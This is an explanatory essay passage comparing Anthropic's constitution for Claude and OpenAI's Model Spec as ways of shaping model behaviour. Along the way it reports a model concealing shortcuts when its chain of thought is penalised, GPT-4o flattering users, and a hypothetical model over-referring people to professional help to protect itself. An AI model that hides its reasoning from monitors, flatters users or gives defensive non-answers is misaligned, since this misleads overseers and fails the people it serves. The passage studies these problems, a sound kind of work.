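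In *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”*, Redwood Research examined OpenAI's evidence from outside the company. The reviewer concluded that this evidence removed about 80% of the extra concern the accidental grading would otherwise have caused. Penalising a model's reasoning can clearly make it conceal shortcuts, but a limited amount of such penalising may do little measurable harm.

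### Fixed rules and judgment in Claude's constitution

In *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), Anthropic chose a short list of absolute prohibitions and left most other decisions to the model's judgment. According to the document, rules make behaviour more predictable and violations easier to identify, don't depend on anyone's good sense, and make a model harder to manipulate. But they often fail to anticipate a situation, and following them rigidly can then defeat their purpose. Anthropic therefore prefers rules where mistakes would have very serious consequences, where judgment may be unreliable, or where the lack of a firm commitment would invite manipulation.

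Anthropic's constitution for Claude contains seven hard constraints. Among other things, Claude should never give serious help to someone seeking weapons capable of mass casualties, create malicious code that could cause significant damage, or substantially undermine Anthropic's ability to oversee and correct advanced AI. No benefit can outweigh these constraints, unlike ordinary principles. They also allow no violations, whereas the limits in a constrained Markov decision process (CMDP) usually allow some as long as the average stays low. Askell and colleagues accept that this strictness will sometimes lead to the wrong action, and think a persuasive argument for violating a constraint should make Claude more suspicious.

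All seven forbid actions and none sets a goal, so Claude can always comply with all of them by refusing. They cannot conflict with one another, unlike the shop's instructions to be generous and to follow the returns policy. The drawback is that Claude must not undermine legitimate human oversight even if doing so would prevent someone else's bioweapons attack.

A hard constraint applies when Claude knows, or thinks it quite likely, that an action falls into a forbidden category. In less clear cases, Claude is supposed to use judgment, weighing the considerations in the rest of the document. A person who conceals the purpose of a request could therefore get harmful help without Claude breaking the constraint.

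Defaults fall between the prohibitions and the general principles, and Claude follows them unless someone changes them. For instance, a medical provider can turn off the standard guidelines for conversations about suicide, and a debate practice service can turn off balanced treatment of controversial subjects. Because defaults can be changed, a document that Anthropic has to write for everyone can still make use of private information, such as the medical provider's knowledge of who its users are.

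Askell and colleagues give two reasons for relying on judgment. One is that Claude is capable enough to be treated like an experienced professional, who doesn't need a checklist. The other is that training on rigid rules may generalise badly. If Anthropic trained Claude always to recommend professional help when someone raises an emotional topic, even when this wouldn't help the person, Claude might learn that it is the kind of system that protects itself first, and apply that lesson elsewhere.

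The example is hypothetical, and Askell and colleagues present the idea as their current understanding. Gaebler and colleagues found that narrow training can have wider effects: training on biased labels about jobs changed film recommendations. But their experiment didn't test Anthropic's assumption that explaining the reason for a rule prevents unwanted generalisation.

When training relies on judgment, it also matters whose judgment the model learns. By default, Claude should give the response that a thoughtful senior Anthropic employee would consider best, given the goals of the business and the user. That standard can convey much that would be hard to write down. It can also spread assumptions that Anthropic's employees share, and these would be harder to find in the text than a mistaken rule. Anthropic asked various outside experts and earlier Claude models for comments, and they may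 have caught some of these assumptions.

### How the constitution enters training

Anthropic says it replaced its previous constitution, a list of separate principles, because models need to understand the reasons for a principle to apply it in new situations. It uses the new constitution at several stages of training. Claude ranks replies, writes material that helps future models learn the constitution, invents conversations in which the constitution might matter, and writes replies that fit it.

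The announcement doesn't specify how much human labelling remains. People supplied the helpfulness labels in the original version of Constitutional AI, and Fortune's description of the current method implies that they still provide some feedback. Without knowing what they judge, outsiders can't tell whether a habit of Claude's comes from the constitution, Claude's interpretation of it or human labels.

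Anthropic treats the constitution as the final authority, so other training should be consistent with it. That gives its staff a reason to discard labels that contradict the document, such as the old ones that rewarded evasive replies, but it doesn't guarantee that staff will find those labels. Askell and colleagues also warn that the constitution may be unclear or contradictory in places, in which case Claude should follow its spirit. They expect to make important revisions.

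### The Model Spec and users' feedback

OpenAI's Model Spec combines hard rules with adjustable defaults. After the GPT-4o update, OpenAI said that no single default could suit hundreds of millions of people in every culture. It said it was working on ways to let users choose between personalities and adjust the model during a conversation.

In the same account, OpenAI said that it starts with the principles in the Model Spec and uses signals such as thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to teach models how to apply them. Such signals are useful because a principle such as "be supportive" doesn't specify what support means for someone who is angry with a friend. But the people who give the ratings then help define the principle. If they reward agreement, the model may learn that being supportive means agreeing. OpenAI acknowledged that desirable qualities such as supportiveness can have unintended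 side effects.

In spring 2025, people also wrote some of the replies that OpenAI's models were trained to imitate, chose between replies in user tests, and tested new models by hand. One of the reward criteria came from the Model Spec. OpenAI therefore used general principles and judgments on outputs at almost every stage, and the GPT-4o failure arose from the balance between them.

Anthropic's description puts more emphasis on having a model apply the written principles, while OpenAI's puts more on users' reactions. Anthropic's approach may reduce the influence of users' taste for flattery on Claude, but it makes the result depend more on how well the judging model understands the principles. When Gaebler and colleagues gave Gemma the whole constitution, the rubric fitted to Gemma's rankings still rewarded sycophancy.

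### How much these reports can show

Developers' reports establish that a failure happened in deployment, sometimes in a system with hundreds of millions of users, which no laboratory study can do. They give little evidence of how often such failures happen. OpenAI had released five major updates to GPT-4o in about a year, but it did not report how many other attempts to train on user feedback had caused no trouble, or how much more often the withdrawn model agreed with people.

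Companies choose what to disclose, and some failures are much easier to notice than others. Many users complained about GPT-4o's flattery, so OpenAI could hardly ignore it. If a model were slightly less likely to accept complaints about clothing as true, the bias would not be obvious in any one conversation. Its developer might never discover the bias, and would face little pressure to disclose it.

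Outside reviewers can assess the published evidence, as Redwood Research did, but the company decides which tests to run and which results to release. Anthropic has said it will use its system cards, the safety reports that accompany new models, to describe how Claude's behaviour departs from the constitution. Because the constitution is public, other researchers can also test Claude against it. They can't test a model against a reward based on users' clicks unless the developer releases the data or the reward model.
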